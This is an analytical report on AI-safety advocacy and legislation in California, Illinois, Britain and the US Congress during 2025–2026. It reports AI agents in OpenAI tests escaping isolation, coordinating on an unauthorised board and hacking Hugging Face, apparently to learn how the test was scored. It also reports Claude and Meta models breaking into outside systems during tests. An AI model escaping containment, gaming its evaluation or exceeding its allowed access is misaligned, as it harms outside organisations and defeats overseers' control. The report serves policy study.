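There is less information about who campaigned in Illinois. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, evidently took part in the public argument. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to a third-hand report on the website anintent. Tech Jacks Solutions, a weak source, lists OpenAI and Anthropic as reported supporters and the trade group TechNet as a reported opponent. If that is right, the two companies that perhaps had the most to lose from an audit did not try to stop it, which again makes it hard to attribute the outcome to the campaigners' wording.

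### Whether these duties reduce extinction risk

The main objection to counting these laws as successes is that they may do very little to reduce extinction risk. They don't prevent anyone from building superintelligence. A company can comply by writing down what it already planned to do, and if it badly underestimates a danger, it will publish the mistaken assessment and continue with its plans.

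To satisfy opponents, Wiener narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. In the final text, a company has to report loss of control over a model if someone dies or is injured. A company whose model copies itself onto outside computers without hurting anyone has to report this only if the model deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. People who fear extinction want to hear about this kind of escape, because a report to the Office of Emergency Services won't help much once a superintelligent system has started killing people.

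Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the moderate groups, made a similar complaint about enforcement. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), it warned that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to learn whether companies were complying. Illinois's auditors should help somewhat. The law firm Akerman notes that they will check whether a developer follows its stated protocols, but that the state gets no power to say which models are good or bad.

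SB 53 does better on systems that a company has not released. About every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and their published plans must cover the possibility that a model gets around human oversight. On this point, the moderates' law comes closer to addressing the open groups' main fear than ControlAI's British amendment, NC12, which did not cover unreleased systems. But the summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't judge their quality.

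Supporters can reply that a weak law gives later legislators something to build on, and audit requirements are good evidence for this. Wiener dropped them in September 2025, and ten months later Illinois had enacted them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. New York's new AI office can also issue rules without another bill, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California officials must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers.

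New York's experience suggests the opposite, that an early, modest law can become the most that a later governor will accept. Its legislature passed a stronger bill than California's, and the governor used California's law as the model for weakening it. California and Illinois have also barred their cities and counties from making rules for these models. It is not yet clear which effect is stronger, because there are only three states to compare, and New York moved down towards California's standard while Illinois moved above it.

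Neither the bills in Congress to ban superintelligence nor Sobel's bill in Britain has passed, so the moderates have won three laws and the other side none. How much that lead matters depends on how useful the laws are. If a ban would reduce extinction risk 100 times as much as an audit law, a 1 percent chance of the ban is worth as much as a certain audit law. Someone who thinks a ban would do only three times as much should prefer the audit law unless the ban has at least a one in three chance. Campaigners on the two sides could agree about every vote and still disagree about who has achieved more, because they value audits differently.

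### The renamed institutes

Governments have adopted security framing too. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name dropped "safety" without adding "security", and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation.

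Britain's AI Security Institute kept working on loss of control after its name changed. Its research agenda, published in May 2025, covered AI systems that might escape human oversight, as well as methods for aligning and controlling them. That July it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The focus on security most clearly displaced work on bias, the kind of near-term harm that critics of extinction talk have long feared such talk would crowd out.

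The American centre's list of tasks is less encouraging for people worried about extinction. The centre promises to focus on "demonstrable" risks, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and plans to assess rival countries' AI systems. Loss of control isn't among the examples. The wording doesn't exclude it, but nobody can demonstrate a takeover by superintelligence in advance. The renaming may not have caused this emphasis, because Newsom's 2024 veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, already described the old institute's work as guidance on national security risks and protection against "demonstrable risks to public safety".

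The experience of the two institutes suggests that security language can protect work on loss of control when the people in charge want that work to continue. This is weak evidence about advocacy, because ministers chose the institutes' names for their own reasons. Advocates who open with cyberattacks can't assume that officials will go on to consider loss of control without being prompted.

### Access outside Congress

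Sponsoring a bill is one of the strongest forms of access because it involves a group in the legislation from the beginning. In California, Encode and Economic Security California Action have each sponsored two bills, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project have each sponsored one. Wiener told KQED that his amendments to SB 1047 reflected advice from safety groups, as well as from academics, start-ups and Anthropic.

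ControlAI has had similar access in Britain, where it helped to write NC12 and Sobel's bill. Talking openly about extinction evidently doesn't prevent a group from helping legislators draft laws. But Wiener's bills reached the governor twice, while NC12 never came to a vote. This may be largely because an individual senator in California can get a bill passed far more easily than a British backbencher can.

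There is very little to count beyond sponsorship. ControlAI publishes how many politicians it has met and what share of them signed its statement, but the moderate groups don't appear to publish anything comparable. The Californian committee's analyses list who registered support for each bill, but not whose staff met which legislators or how often. Former employees of advocacy groups may work in governors' offices or state agencies, but there is no register of such moves. In Britain, ministers' disclosed meetings with non-industry groups are too few to compare one kind of message with another.

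This makes the available record lopsided. The public documents would look the same whether moderate groups were getting several times as many meetings as ControlAI, as their theory predicts, or fewer. A group could settle part of the question by publishing how many legislators it approached, how many agreed to meet and what its first email said.

### Data centres on the ballot

People who mostly don't talk about AI safety have won the largest political victories against the AI industry so far. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected compulsory public hearings on large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against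 data centers in the midterms*.

The movement grew quickly. In the spring, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five measures for the whole year. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, reports that Ballotpedia's count had reached at least 50 by 4 November, and that 46 of the 47 measures decided by then had gone against developers. Early press counts for election day alone were as high as 45, probably because trackers disagreed about which measures qualified.

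Many of the votes weren't close. Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June by 86 percent to 14, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). In November, about three-quarters of voters in the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard also backed bans. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). An October poll in the state found 71 percent in favour of a temporary ban on new construction. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat there after calling his opponent "the face of data centers".

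Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that citizens put more than half of the measures on the ballot. It also cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. Even if the true ratio was a tenth of that, the industry's money bought it very little. However, the places most likely to hold a vote were those where residents had already organised, so 40 wins out of 41 doesn't mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way.

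The election also complicates the earlier finding that voters give AI a low priority. In an NBC exit poll reported by Engadget, 56 percent of respondents said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll is not directly comparable with Seismic's 2025 survey, because it asked about AI and data centres together, and it is easier to call an issue a major factor than to rank it above others. Even so, ignoring AI was a bigger risk for politicians in November 2026 than in 2025.

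Voters cared most about matters close to home. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Others worried about water, noise and farmland. Black-led groups in Memphis, which had fought pollution from an xAI site, saw the issue as part of a much older struggle over where companies put dirty industry. This fits Social Change Lab's British trial, in which environmental harm came first.

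Most of these campaigners are sincerely worried about their electricity bills, not toning down a message about extinction. Their success therefore can't show how much a group loses by stating extinction risk openly. An AI-risk organisation in Berkeley or London that started campaigning about water would not have the same personal stake as neighbours with a dry well, and those neighbours might reasonably ask why it was involved.

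The measures would also limit AI less than the margins suggest. Many apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, or last for a limited period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A developer turned away by one town can try another. The National Law Review reports that owners of existing data centres may charge higher rents because they will face less competition. Local bans would slow the development of superintelligence only if companies began to run out of places to build, and nothing in the November results shows that they have.

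Landes (2026) argues in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the backlash gives lawmakers leverage over where companies build, what taxes they pay and how utilities charge them, but doesn't amount to agreement on banning advanced AI. A politician can please the voters behind the backlash by making technology companies pay for their own power lines.

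## Extinction risk in the US Congress

The towns that voted on data centres in November mostly argued about water and electricity, but some politicians in Congress have taken up superintelligence. MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI US were already warning congressional offices about extinction risk before the summer of 2026. The news then changed a great deal, and by several accounts members of Congress began to receive these groups differently.

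### Before the summer of 2026

Before then, ControlAI, which is open about extinction risk, had by its own count briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. That is about eight offices a month for each full-time employee, compared with a little over three meetings a month in Britain and 11 in Canada. American offices are easier to get into, though, because visitors often see an aide. If the 18 members belong to those 90 offices, about four in five offices sent only staff.

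Ninety offices would be about a sixth of Congress, so most members had probably never heard the extinction warning from ControlAI. But the meetings show that a group could warn of extinction and keep getting appointments well before the news helped it.

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group, also lobbied Congress for binding safety rules on advanced AI. It closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money from donors, which is very weak evidence of how the congressional staff it briefed responded to its arguments.

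Some members had already put the argument into bills. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would require government testing of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Support for this bill later became the compromise request of PauseAI US's volunteers. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists a minimum fine of $1 million a day for violations. According to a summary on CongressDocket, a bill-tracking website, the bill defines artificial superintelligence and an "adverse AI incident", which can involve loss of control or scheming by an AI system. The bill therefore contained a legal term for the events of July 2026 more than nine months before they happened. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, where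 only one of the 28 members cosponsored it.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, also knew the argument. In March 2026, four months before any AI had escaped, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The bill's opening, which Sanders's office published as *AI Data Center Moratorium*, combines near-term harms with the larger danger. It quotes Bill Gates's prediction that people won't be needed "for most things" and mentions Amazon's plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers. It also cites warnings about losing control of AI and the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit superintelligence.

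### The break-in and the resignation

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had meant to keep them in an isolated environment while it measured their hacking skills. They got onto the internet instead, and OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also reached four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

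METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August, after investigating, that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on an outside company. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The journalist Chris Hedges gives a more alarming account in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, saying that the swarm "developed its own goals rather than those assigned to it". METR's explanation is less dramatic, since agents trying to find out how a test is scored are still trying to do well on it, but it is still concerning that hundreds of them would attack a company for that reason.

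Other companies soon made similar admissions. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after somebody misconfigured a test.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the week of 5 September, warning that AI could kill all humans by the end of the decade. In a post about the political response, TheZvi calls the resignation the tipping point. He quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues.

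Coxon said much the same thing as MIRI, but he had just left a job at one of the companies building the technology. García Martínez relies on this kind of backing in her British briefings. His resignation is hard to class as an outside event that helped the open groups, because in resigning he stated extinction risk outright.

The July attack is also hard to classify because two descriptions of it are accurate. A group using security framing could present it as a cyberattack on an American company, while MIRI could present it as an early case of AI systems secretly working together to get around the people in charge, as it had predicted. A legislator who had never heard of superintelligence would have had good reason to worry about either.

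### Soares's meetings and Casar's conversion

Soares says he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. He told Matt Stieb of New York magazine's Intelligencer that a planned meeting with one representative in Washington kept growing as others stopped in. "We must have had six members coming through frantically asking a bunch of questions," he said, in a passage that TheZvi reprints. They wanted to know how much time was left and what they should do.

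Soares is the only source for this story. He doesn't name the members, and his phrasing suggests six is a guess. Even if the number is right, it is a little over one percent of the House of Representatives.

His impression that it was the "first time that they were asking those questions" is the most useful part of his account. If years of blunt talk had prepared these members for the summer's news, they should already have asked such basic questions. It sounds more as if the news frightened them and they then looked for someone to explain it. But they chose Soares, who was a plausible choice partly because he had written a well-known book about this danger.

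TheZvi writes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also directly convinced Greg Casar of the existential danger, and that this laid the groundwork for Casar's response to the attack and to Coxon's resignation. Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing House Democrats. TheZvi doesn't quote Casar or say how he knows. TheZvi presents the claim as proof that Yudkowsky's methods work, so he had an obvious reason to favor it.

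According to TheZvi, a member of Congress read a very blunt book and went on to sponsor a ban on superintelligence. If TheZvi is right, this is the best example of candor succeeding in Congress. MIRI's unnamed admirers there did nothing comparable in public.

Casar himself talks mostly about security. In an NPR interview on 14 September, carried by the Ohio station WYSO as *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he called superintelligence "an AI superweapon" and his bill "a baseline national security issue". When the interviewer raised mass extinction, he talked about safety rules, export controls and international agreements. Casar may have learned about the danger from MIRI's blunt message but chosen a different one for radio listeners because he didn't expect bluntness to work as well on them.

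### The Senate hearing

A subcommittee of the Senate's Homeland Security Committee held a hearing that autumn called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The witnesses included Chris Painter, the president of METR, and Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, whose experiments García Martínez describes to British legislators. A legal expert and a cybersecurity expert also testified, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for AI 2027, a scenario of how AI could escape human control.

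The hearing was recorded, but the most detailed description TheZvi gives is by Tenobrus, a pseudonymous social media user who watched it because few others would. Tenobrus found the senators well informed. They knew the details of the Hugging Face attack, most understood terms such as misalignment and recursive self-improvement (RSI), and one asked, "Should we just make RSI illegal?" Hawley brought a slide about Hugging Face. By this account, all the senators present wanted tougher liability for AI developers and new legislation soon, and they disagreed mainly about how far to go.

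Tenobrus adds that the senators took recursive self-improvement seriously, but "not necessarily to the extent of talking about xrisk", meaning existential risk. They talked about models that would become much more capable, harder to control and able to cause deaths. These points make up most of the argument for extinction risk, without its conclusion. Tenobrus was delighted by what he saw, but cautioned that this was one hearing with a small part of Congress. A senator's fluent use of technical terms may reflect a good staff briefing the night before.

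None of the five witnesses came from MIRI, PauseAI or ControlAI, although MIRI and ControlAI had both testified in Canada. METR and Apollo test AI systems, so they were obvious choices for questions about agents that had escaped from a test. Kokotajlo has been as blunt about where AI could lead as any of the groups that state extinction risk outright, so the committee evidently did not exclude people for being blunt. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who sent a statement to the hearing, asked for whistleblower protections, rapid incident reports, containment that starts during training, and liability. The first two resemble what California had already enacted.

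### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced a proposal to ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026, with Casar as his partner in the House. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The July attack was probably at least part of what prompted the announcement, because Sanders's office cited the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the reason for acting. Coxon's warning can't have prompted it, because he had not yet resigned.

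Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, after changing its definition of superintelligence. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that people could easily modify to do so. Some would say that AI systems on sale in 2026 already met that description. The later release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only an AI that "exceeds" humans across most domains, or one that could "destroy or disempower humanity".

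The word "destroy" was new, as the earlier summary had mentioned only disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the government. The sponsors became more explicit about extinction as they moved from an announcement to a bill, while ControlAI and its British allies became less explicit. Both American summaries identify banned systems by what they can do, unlike the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which relies on the amount of computing used in training.

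The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", in which the government would dissolve it.

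The part that would affect companies soonest is a ban on systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill lists six of these, including the ability to do any of the following:

- Automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development.
- Help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
- Get round restrictions in order to hack into computers.
- Deceive humans.
- Modify its own functions.

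A system needs only one of these traits to be illegal, and the ban covers possessing or funding it as well as building it. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the sponsors' press release attributes two of the traits to current models, the ability to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". On that description, the leading AI companies would be breaking the law as soon as it took effect. The article also objects that people could face criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

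The point about current models is strong. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, but deceiving humans is such a common trait that the bill could prohibit a great many ordinary systems. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by fixing it. But nobody yet knows how to make a capable model reliably incapable of deception. These objections concern how much the bill would prohibit, so they would apply equally if Sanders had justified it with job losses and never mentioned extinction.

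### Support for the ban

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and some were blunter than its sponsors. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times that quoted him, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules.

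Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, did not endorse the ban, but talk of superintelligence clearly wasn't what put him off. He said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he wanted "a more measured approach". Three weeks earlier he had made a large request himself, calling on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable deal to end reckless competition over AI.

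Other members of Congress responded to that summer's events with more modest proposals. On the day Sanders announced the ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. That month, ten House members from both parties also asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, citing agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

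| Bill | Introduced | Lead sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Government testing of the most powerful systems |
| AI data centre moratorium | March 2026 | Sanders (independent), Ocasio-Cortez (Democrat) | No new AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | September 2026 | Gottheimer (Democrat), Lawler (Republican) | Voluntary guidelines for using AI agents |
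| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI |

The bipartisan bills are for testing or guidelines, while the bills that would stop companies from building something come from the left. Warnings about superintelligence come from both sides. Hawley, a very conservative Republican, put superintelligence and loss of control into a bill nearly a year before Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence. So Republicans who avoid the ban probably object more to its severity, the new federal department or its sponsors than to the idea that AI could get out of control. But there are only four bills, and the ban has both the bluntest language about humanity's destruction and the strictest demands, so we can't fully tell which of the two puts Republicans off.

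The fear that AI extinction risk will become a partisan issue also looks most realistic in Congress. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives on Capitol Hill see the ban as a top priority for Congress and for potential Democratic presidential candidates. Sanders called on candidates to start talking about it. If the ban becomes a test of loyalty in the 2028 primaries, some Republicans who now worry about rogue AI may find it harder to say so.

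### The White House and the midterms

Trump rejected this approach at the United Nations on 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. He attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win outright. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he added, as quoted by Common Dreams.

In the same speech, Trump told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" made it sound fake. He seemed unaware that "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning. The change could be a nuisance for campaigners, because a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI to anyone who adopts his vocabulary.

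In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release. In September he announced plans for an AI Force and an AI "czar", and in early October he chose Jay Clayton to lead the effort. But he did not concede in any of these steps that superintelligence might kill everyone or that the government should stop anyone from building it.

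The midterm elections improved the bill's prospects a little. Afterwards, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pass a national moratorium on data centres, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, made similar demands and said they couldn't wait until 2027. But overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and no plausible Democratic majority is that large.

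S. 5493 will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In mid-November Reason was still quoting the bill's text as introduced, which suggests that no committee had amended it.

Casar has already begun to describe a smaller bill. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) the next day. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" against it and thought the bill might win some Republican votes. The senator's question about making recursive self-improvement illegal suggests that his hope has some basis.

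A narrower bill would help test whether the ban is struggling because of its message or its scope. If Casar keeps warning about uncontrollable AI but drops the new department and the general pause, and Republicans then cosponsor the bill, that would be good evidence that the larger request had put them off.

### Whether candor or the incidents opened doors

Groups that state extinction risk openly prefer the explanation that their years of doing so prepared members of Congress to understand the summer's news. TheZvi says this about Casar. On this account, a member who had heard from ControlAI that AI systems might scheme against their developers would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as part of a larger problem, while others saw an ordinary security failure.

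Another explanation is that the incidents would have gotten anyone with something to say about AI a hearing in Congress. The members who asked Soares how much time they had left seem to have been new to the subject. The Senate invited METR and Apollo, which had spent years building tests, and Gottheimer and Lawler responded to the danger of rogue agents with voluntary guidelines. All of that might have happened even if MIRI had never softened or sharpened its message.

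The timing suggests that the incidents, rather than candor alone, made Congress treat the issue as urgent. ControlAI had briefed more than 90 offices and MIRI had published a bestseller before most members showed any visible urgency. Within about two months of the attack, members had introduced two new bills and ten House members had signed a letter.

The content of the ban is harder to explain without the earlier campaigning. Someone who knew only that AI agents had hacked a company would probably ask for better containment, tougher liability or guidelines, as Turner, Gottheimer and Lawler did. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence is an unusual response to a hack, but Sanders didn't have to invent it. The Future of Life Institute had demanded one in October 2025, and he had cited that demand in March. Sanders and Hawley, the two senators who made the most use of the incident, had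 both already written about loss of control in bills. This suggests that advocates had influenced which solutions were available when members looked for one.

However, the groups that state extinction risk outright may not deserve the credit. Sanders's March bill cites scientists, company heads and the Future of Life Institute's statement, which lists extinction last among its concerns. Nothing in the bill suggests that a briefing by MIRI or ControlAI influenced it.

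Comparing how many meetings each group had with members of Congress would help separate the effect of candor from that of the incidents. If MIRI's meetings quadrupled between June and October while those of a group that leads with cyberattacks only doubled, candor would seem to have helped once events made it believable. If both quadrupled, the incidents would be the simpler explanation. American lobbying reports list the issues lobbied on and the chambers contacted, but not the individual members, so the groups would have to publish their own meeting records.

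Equal growth wouldn't be conclusive either. MIRI's warnings could have made members more willing to meet with every AI safety group, which would have helped the moderates as much as MIRI. The diaries would look the same if candor had no effect.

A better test would compare members of Congress rather than advocacy groups. ControlAI knows which offices it briefed before July, so researchers could check whether those members were more likely than others to speak publicly about loss of control, or to cosponsor a bill on it, by the end of the year. If 10 percent of the other members had done so, the figure among the about 90 briefed offices would need to be a little over 20 percent for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

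Offices that agree to a briefing may already be more interested in AI, which would exaggerate the effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing offices that met ControlAI shortly before the attack with offices whose meetings had already been arranged but fell after it. But at about ten briefings a month, the comparison would include too few offices to detect anything but a very large effect.

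## Accusations of bad faith against both kinds of group

By the autumn of 2026, as Congress took more interest in warnings about AI, opponents of regulation were increasingly attacking the motives of the people giving those warnings. Soares thinks groups that hide their main fear invite suspicion. If he is right, groups that state extinction risk outright should rarely be accused of having a hidden agenda, and less often than groups that moderate their message. Published accusations offer a rough test of this, although many accusers don't distinguish between the two kinds of group.

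### Six different charges

An accusation of bad faith is a claim that a group's stated reasons are not its real ones. Calling a warning alarmist is a different complaint, but the two often come together. In May 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, said on a podcast that losing control of superintelligence was a legitimate worry that Anthropic had hyped far beyond the evidence. To that point he was only saying that the company was wrong, but he then added that there was "an agenda here", according to the partisan news site Freedom Bunker. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, called the warnings "made up", in the words of The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation. That could mean they are false or that somebody invented them on purpose.

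| Charge | What the accuser claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden agenda | The group wants something other than safety | Private documents that contradict its public ones |
| Regulatory capture | The group wants rules that protect established companies from competitors | Rules that burden small firms without making anyone safer |
| Product hype | Companies warn of danger to make their AI look powerful | Internal plans to use the warnings in marketing |
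| Coordinated funding | A few donors pay for what look like many independent voices | Donors who dictate the message |
| Paid messengers | Video creators or journalists repeat the warning for money | Secret payments, or sponsors who control the content |
| Incitement | The warning drives people to violence | Calls for violence, or tolerance of them |

Critics who accuse a group of hiding its agenda, seeking regulatory capture or hyping a product are questioning its motives. Payments to advocates, creators or journalists involve bad faith only if the money changes what they say. A speaker can also drive a listener to violence without bad faith, by giving a warning the speaker sincerely believes.

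These charges come from the left as well as the right. After Coxon's resignation, the British magazine Prospect argued that the AI industry had set the terms of debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are too powerful for anyone else to understand. The argument combines the charge of product hype with the older complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

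### Anthropic's warnings and its products

Anthropic needs separate treatment because it sells AI while warning of its dangers. MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI have no AI models that regulation could protect, so an accusation that fits Anthropic may not fit them.

The best-known accusation followed an October 2025 essay in which Jack Clark, a founder of Anthropic, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

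Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said in a statement quoted by Crypto News Navigator that the company and the administration both wanted America to keep its lead in AI. These replies address the accusation of disloyalty rather than that of regulatory capture. Anthropic's better answer is that legislation it has supported exempts smaller developers. The main duties in California's SB 53, for example, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

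An exemption protects a start-up only until it grows, though. Suppose a stricter law required audits and staff costing $10 million a year. That would be 2 percent of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, and 0.02 percent for one with $50 billion. The larger company has some commercial reason to welcome such a law, even if it also sincerely wants safer AI. But almost any safety rule with fixed costs has this effect, including the rules for aircraft and medicines. Anthropic could gain an advantage from regulation, but this does not show that it wants regulation for that reason.

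Sacks attacked again in August 2026, calling Amodei's plan for federal oversight a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay on slowing AI down. He wanted companies to assess risks before training a frontier model, government agencies or bodies they license to test the model, and a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) appeared the next day, soon after Anthropic had listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It objects that the likely testers are organisations with ties to Anthropic's founders, investors and their friends.

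That is a reasonable objection to the choice of testers, and lawmakers could address much of it by barring anyone with a stake in an AI company from paying for its tests. The objection doesn't show that Amodei's fear is fake. He also wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Such a delay is expensive, but outsiders have only the company's account of its length and purpose.

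Amodei seems to have lost some access. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that White House officials advised against a meeting with Trump because Amodei was "a little too weird" for him. They also obtained a Trump political adviser's memo about effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. The adviser claims that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and names Amodei as one of the people behind its network. Curi and Caputo's sources say Trump's allies see Amodei as an easy target because of his politics as well as his warnings, so it is unclear whether his candor about AI risk lost him the meeting.

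### Donors in common

Critics can use donations to accuse almost any group of bad faith, whatever it says about AI. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) discussed a Politico report on billionaire-backed AI advisers in Washington, and claimed in its headline that the advisers were there to create policies favouring Silicon Valley.

Sacks made the broadest version of this charge in November 2025, when he blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups funded by a few wealthy donors, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarm who has mapped hundreds of organisations. She estimates that donors including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, have put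 more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI.

Her total covers efforts to study the risk or reduce it. The largest donor, Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has paid for technical research, some of it at AI companies. So $1 billion is far too high a figure for what Sacks calls "propaganda money". Sacks also cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in so many ways that very little can be inferred about donors from this gap. Extinction also came last in Seismic's American message test, which would be odd if the donors had bought public fear of it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, similarly told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs.

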